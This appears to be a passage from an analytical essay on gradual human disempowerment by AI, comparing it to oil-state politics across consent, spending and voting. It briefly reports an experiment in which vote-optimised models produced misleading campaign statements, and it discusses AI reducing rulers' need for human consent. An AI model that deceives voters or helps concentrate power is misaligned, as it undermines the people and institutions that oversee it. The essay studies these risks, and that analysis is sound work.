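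Consent includes votes, jury verdicts and the willingness of officials and soldiers to carry out orders. A ruler who wants to break up a demonstration needs people willing to do it, and in many revolutions the army refused. Armed drones and automated surveillance could reduce the number of people who have to agree. AI agents sometimes refuse too, as some did during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but a developer could train that reluctance out of them.

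Consent seems to be the least damaged of these channels for now. Renters and state legislatures forced changes in pricing software, and a Los Angeles jury found against two of the world's largest companies. But AI may still affect what people consent to. In El and Zou's experiment, models trained to win votes produced more misleading campaign statements.

Kulveit and colleagues build on earlier work on AI's effect on single institutions and treat the erosion as a problem for society as a whole. The channels support one another. Strikes helped working people win the vote, and governments used taxes to pay for the courts that now hear complaints against landlords. People who lost their economic leverage might keep the vote for a long time but find it harder to defend.

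### When people are a minority of the market

An invented example shows how the spending channel could fail. System A is worth 10 to human buyers and 4 to AI-run buyers. System B is worth 6 to human buyers and 9 to AI-run buyers, perhaps because it is fast and easy for other software to use but hard for people to understand. Suppose each system grows in proportion to its average worth, weighted by how much each kind of buyer spends. If people account for a share h of spending, then

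**average worth of A = 10h + 4(1 − h) = 4 + 6h**

**average worth of B = 6h + 9(1 − h) = 9 − 3h**

The two are equal when h is 5/9, so A spreads faster only while people account for more than about 56 percent of spending.

| Human share of spending | Average worth of A | Average worth of B | Ratio of A to B after ten rounds, starting equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 6.3 | 55 |
| 70% | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
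| 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 8.1 | 0.04 |

People value A more than B in every row. The covariance between fitness and their benefit turns negative because their preferences count for less. This can happen without people becoming poorer. If human spending rises from $800 to $1,200 while AI-run spending rises from $200 to $1,200, people spend 50 percent more, but their share of spending falls from 80 to 50 percent and B overtakes A. This resembles the dilution of human help in Lo and Zhao's model.

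The example assumes that everyone buys from one pool. In many markets, a company could sell A to people and B to machines, and A would survive as long as people's spending covered the cost of making it. The 56 percent threshold matters more for things that people and machines share, such as scarce chips and electricity, or the one design a developer can afford to build next. The systems made for people could then improve slowly, or cost more because machines outbid people for computing.

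### Owners, voters and human principals

People would still own the companies and data centres in this story, but that would protect only the owners' leverage. People own the oil in oil states too. Kuwait's oil income has human beneficiaries who decide how to spend it, and the rentier-state argument is about everyone else. Ownership protects people in general only if most of them own a good deal or the owners choose to share.

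Legal ownership also depends on someone to enforce it. Western oil companies had contracts for the oil they extracted, but in the 1970s governments took much of it from them. Small shareholders would be even less able than those companies to defend their property against a government that no longer needed them. Sharing the income more widely helps, but a government can also cut the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap.

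Some readers took Laine's earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, to be about inequality between rich and poor, and raised a related objection. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.) In a note added later, Laine replied that "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money, and that he was more worried about whether society would still have a reason to care about people at all. He also expected AI to make people who already hold power more effective and harder to displace. The argument is then less about how income is distributed, but spreading ownership widely would still help, because it would give more people a say in what the factories and data centres do.

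Votes and legal rights provide a better defence, since neither depends on having a job. Retired people do little paid work, and rich democracies still spend a large part of their budgets on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Research on oil also supports this objection, because it finds no consistent harm to countries that were already democratic. However, today's pensioners live among working people who pay for the system and expect to retire themselves. No country has tried to maintain democracy when hardly anyone's work was needed.

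AI-run buyers may also act for the people or organizations that instruct them. An agent that orders groceries for a family should buy what the family wants, so its spending counts as human spending in the example. If AI-run buyers make 70 percent of purchases, A stays ahead as long as at least about 37 percent of their spending follows human buyers' preferences. That condition doesn't seem especially demanding, though sellers in experiments have already learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

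It also matters whose preferences an agent follows, since an agent loyal to a landlord is no help to his tenants. The more purchases companies make for other companies, the less that spending reflects what any household wants, even if every agent involved is loyal.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is questionable, because mass unemployment would reduce the number of customers who can pay for AI, and angry voters might restrict it or stop the construction of data centres. Either could slow AI down while people still had leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a slow loss of influence may never cause a crisis severe enough to provoke this reaction, and that countries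 which restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. Neither side can cite a precedent, so the criticism makes disempowerment less certain but not unlikely.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil replaces taxes but very little labour. Even a ruler with enormous oil revenue needs people to run the oil fields, the ministries and the army. The Shah of Iran had such revenue until strikes by oil workers cut off much of it in 1978, and he lost power within months. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that his reliance on oil had left him without the support of any independent social class. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI might need neither the workers nor the allies, so in this respect the record of oil states probably understates the danger.

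In other respects, the comparison with oil states overstates the risk. An oil state sells to foreigners, so its income doesn't suffer if its own citizens are poor. AI companies sell mostly to businesses that sell to households, and would lose income if households could no longer buy things. Oil is also profitable because it is scarce and found in particular places. Software is easy to copy, and competition between AI developers could push prices down until most of the gains went to users. How scarce AI remains will depend largely on chips, electricity and the few companies able to train the best models.

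The research on oil also measures democracy, which is different from human benefit. Citizens of Qatar have little say in how they are governed but are among the richest people in the world. A government or company that lived on AI income could likewise provide generously for people. People would then depend on its goodwill, since they could no longer withhold anything it needed, and they would have no good way to object if it stopped providing for them.

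Who collects the income may matter most. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only after governments took the profits from private companies. They also cite research suggesting that oil does political harm only where the state dominates the industry. Private companies collect most AI revenue today, so AI looks more like oil in the 1960s than in the 1980s. If AI follows that precedent, an authoritarian government that nationalized it would be more dangerous than one that left it with several competing companies and taxed them. But the oil companies of the 1960s couldn't replace a country's workforce, so their record doesn't show whether AI companies that could would be safe in private hands.

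In the outline of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose that developers build technology that keeps people relevant. A tool that makes a nurse better at her job preserves more of her leverage than one that replaces her. But companies will often have a commercial reason to prefer the replacement, so building tools that keep people relevant would probably require public money or rules. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation, and research into how much influence people are losing. Norway's experience is a reason to start early, because Norwegian voters could decide what to do with the oil money while their government still needed their taxes.
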